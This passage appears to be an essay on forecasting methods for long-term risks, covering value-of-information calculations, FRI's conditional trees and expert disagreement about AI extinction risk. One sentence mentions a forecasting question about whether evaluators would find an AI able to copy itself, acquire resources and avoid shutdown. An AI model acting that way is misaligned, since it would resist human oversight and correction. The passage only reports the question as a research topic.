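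A suitable experiment would be fairly simple. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) proposed randomised trials in which some policymakers would see forecasts on carefully linked questions and others would see forecasts on questions picked from public websites. The trials would measure how quickly each group changed its views. Faster changes would not necessarily mean better decisions, since a policymaker can change their mind quickly and be wrong.

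In May 2026 RAND published *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026), a paper for American intelligence analysts. It presents forecasting as an addition to scenario planning, red-team analysis and the agencies' other structured techniques, not a replacement for them. Stebbins and colleagues expect the combination to improve analysts' judgements about the future and express uncertainty more clearly. This is a sensible way to introduce forecasting to people who already use those techniques. However, the agencies had hardly tested the techniques by 2016, when Artner and colleagues recommended controlled experiments. If the combined method did well, it would be hard to tell whether forecasting or the older techniques were responsible.

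### What an answer is worth

Forecasters have limited time, so somebody has to choose which questions they answer. One way is to calculate how far each answer would move the forecast on average, whichever way it went. For an outcome with a 10% chance, two indicators compare as follows:

| | Stronger indicator | Weaker indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of appearing if the outcome is coming | 60% | 50% |
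| Chance of appearing otherwise | 20% | 45% |
| Overall chance of appearing | 24% | 45.5% |
| Forecast if it appears | 25% | 11.0% |
| Forecast if it does not | 5.3% | 9.2% |
| Average shift | 7.2 points | 0.9 points |

For the stronger indicator, the average shift is 0.24 × 15 + 0.76 × 4.7, or about 7.2 percentage points. There is also a shortcut. If *p* is the probability of the outcome, and *a* and *b* are the chances of seeing the indicator with and without it, then

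average shift = 2 × p × (1 − p) × |a − b|

The average shift depends on the difference between the two chances, whereas the strength of a sign that has appeared depends on their ratio. A sign with chances of 2% and 0.1% has a ratio of 20, but its average shift is only a third of a point because it will hardly ever appear. The best questions are therefore about signs that are both telling and reasonably likely. Karger and colleagues give the example of asking whether the Red Sox will win the World Series as part of a forecast about AI. The question is worthless because the chances are the same in every future, which makes the average shift zero.

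The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which has done most of the work on this problem, uses a different scale. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, measure how much of the uncertainty about the outcome an answer would remove on average. Uncertainty here means entropy:

H(p) = −p × log p − (1 − p) × log(1 − p)

An answer that settled the matter would score 100%. On this scale, the stronger indicator scores about 10% and the weaker one about 0.14%. The gap is much wider than in the table because small changes in belief score very low on this measure.

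### When the weaker indicator is the better one

Neither measure depends on when the answer arrives. Suppose a government sees a 10% chance that its main gas supplier will cut it off in 2032, which would cost $10 billion. An import terminal would prevent the whole loss, but it costs $1.05 billion and takes three years to build. At 10%, the terminal would save $1 billion on average, slightly less than it costs, so the government does not build it.

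The stronger indicator is whether the supplier leaves the country's storage tanks unfilled in 2031. By then it is too late to build anything, so for this decision the indicator is worth nothing. The weaker one is whether the supplier signs a large contract with another customer in 2027. A contract would raise the risk to just under 11%, enough to justify the terminal. The average gain from knowing about it is

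0.455 × (0.1099 × $10 billion − $1.05 billion) ≈ $22 million

If the stronger indicator had been available in 2027, it would have been worth about $350 million. Reading the trade press is still worthwhile for a return of $22 million.

This works only because the decision was already close. If the terminal cost $1.2 billion, an 11% risk would not justify it, and the government would do the same thing whatever it learned about the contract. A decision-maker should therefore work out which probability would change the decision, then look for indicators that could move the forecast past it in time. A forecast can also provide some of the later sign's value early, if someone can estimate in 2027 whether the tanks will be full in 2031, though four years is about as far ahead as Scoblic and Tetlock would trust a forecast.

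### How FRI found informative questions

FRI tested its method on an extreme outcome, human extinction caused by AI before 2100. Between May 2022 and October 2023, its researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, for about an hour each. Interviewees first gave a probability of extinction, then named events that they thought were at least 10% likely by an early date, such as 2030, and would change that probability a lot. Next they imagined that one of those events had happened and looked for a further event that could happen by a later date. The result is a conditional tree, in which each branch starts from the assumption that an earlier event has occurred.

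Interviewees tended to propose dramatic, improbable events, although duller, more likely ones would have been more useful. The institute's staff turned the suggestions into 75 questions and sometimes adjusted a threshold to make the answer less predictable.

To measure the value of a question, the institute asked superforecasters for the chance of the event and for two conditional forecasts, the chance of extinction if the event happened and if it did not. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting sites. The highest-scoring question overall, about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and meet an ineffectual response, scored 6.3%, compared with 0.00% for popular questions about AI-made films and chess.

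This is encouraging but preliminary. Only eight superforecasters rated the interview questions, and seven of them rated the popular ones. The forecasting sites had not been trying to find informative questions. The scores record how much people *expect* to change their minds. Nobody can check those expectations until the answers arrive and the same people forecast again. Choosing the highest-scoring questions from a long list also tends to favour those whose value someone has overestimated.

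McCaslin and colleagues found that forecasters often committed the conjunction fallacy at first, giving probabilities that could not all be correct. For example, someone might give extinction a 1% chance, an event a 20% chance, and extinction after that event a 10% chance. The last two figures imply a 2% chance that both happen, twice the 1% they gave extinction overall. Asking for all three numbers at least makes the contradiction visible.

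A question's value of information also depends on who is asking it. For the experts, most of whom were very worried about AI, the most informative question was whether anyone would have built a highly capable AI that was also reliably safe by 2070. It scored 14.7% for them and 0.4% for the sceptical superforecasters. Whether small groups would be able to make a virus capable of causing extinction was more informative for the superforecasters, scoring 1.4% for them and 0.2% for the experts. A team that selects questions by value of information should therefore collect estimates from the people whose decisions it hopes to inform.

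Four of the most informative questions are now on a public platform, in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024). Visitors can forecast extinction assuming each event happens and assuming it doesn't. The series closes in 2100.

### How far the forecasts moved people

In April and May 2023, FRI brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, and asked them to find out why they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes their eight weeks of reading, forecasting and discussion. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31. The table gives each group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

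| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even these small changes had little to do with the discussion. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to get from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and should bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. Questions about the near-term economic effects of AI looked even less useful.

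The two groups disagreed mainly about timing. Both thought AI would very probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The worried group gave a 40% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. But the worried group typically expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics typically expected this by 2450. Because those dates are four centuries apart, a question that resolves by 2030 could do little to settle the disagreement.

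The conditional questions failed to produce agreement, but they were still useful because both groups learned that arguing about next year's economic figures would achieve very little. The result is a reason not to expect a set of short-term questions to settle a dispute about the distant future.

### Short questions, long outcomes and technicalities

A question cluster is useful only if its short-term answers are related to the long-term outcome. Karger and colleagues admit that no one knows how quickly that relationship weakens over time. The calculations above assume chances of 60% and 20%. If the true figures are 40% and 30%, the average shift falls from 7.2 points to 1.8, and a team that relied on the original estimates would change its forecast far too much.

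People can also agree on a measurement and disagree about what it means. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey by METR and FRI of eight experts and ten superforecasters, was prompted by such a disagreement. Researchers were getting better at measuring whether AI can do AI research, but still disagreed about whether the resulting acceleration would transform the economy. People could likewise disagree about what the signs chosen for the no-Singularity histories mean.

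Questions can resolve on technicalities too. One expert told FRI to watch for AI systems that help to develop other AI systems or start to expand their own capabilities. The question writers turned this into a question for 2026 that would resolve "yes" if AI alone had written three review articles in reasonably good journals and three apps in commercial use. Three poor apps that a few people had paid for would meet the second condition. The question could just as easily resolve "no" when it shouldn't, since an AI could expand its own capabilities in a laboratory without writing any apps.

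The question writers tried to prevent this by listing the ways each draft question could give a false "yes" or "no". Another remedy is to have a panel of specialists decide whether the event that matters has happened. A panel can recognise a feeble app, but its members may disagree, and forecasters then have to predict the panel's decision as well as the event. It seems best to include both kinds of question and be suspicious when their answers conflict.

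### Scoring one chance in a thousand

Very small probabilities are hard to obtain. In a 2023 survey by FRI, the typical estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but about 750,000 times smaller when they answered in the form "1 in X". Neither number is reliable enough to use in a calculation.

Forecasts of unlikely events are also hard to score. Karger and colleagues prefer the logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty for calling an event impossible if it then happens. But changing the score does not create more evidence. Suppose there are 100 unrelated disasters, each with a true chance of 1 in 1,000. One forecaster gives exactly that figure, and a rival says 1 in 10,000. There is about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) that none of the disasters happens, in which case the rival gets the better score, even under the logarithmic score.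 It would take almost 700 such questions to have an even chance of seeing at least one disaster.

Karger and colleagues therefore suggest scoring forecasters partly on how well they predict one another. In reciprocal scoring, two separate teams of accurate forecasters each estimate the other team's median forecast, so they get feedback within days instead of decades. Forecasters who know that the other team is trying to be accurate should do best by working out the right answer. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that both teams may make the same mistake.

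Conditional trees offer a partial solution. Someone who gives a nuclear war a chance of 1 in 1,000 might split it into three steps: a deadly clash at sea (10%), attacks on the mainland if there is a clash (10%), and the use of nuclear weapons if there are such attacks (10%). If a forecaster gives 100 events like the first step a 10% chance each, about ten should happen, which is enough to learn something about the forecaster. The last step has no comparable record, so a forecaster could be wrong about it by a factor of ten without anyone finding out.
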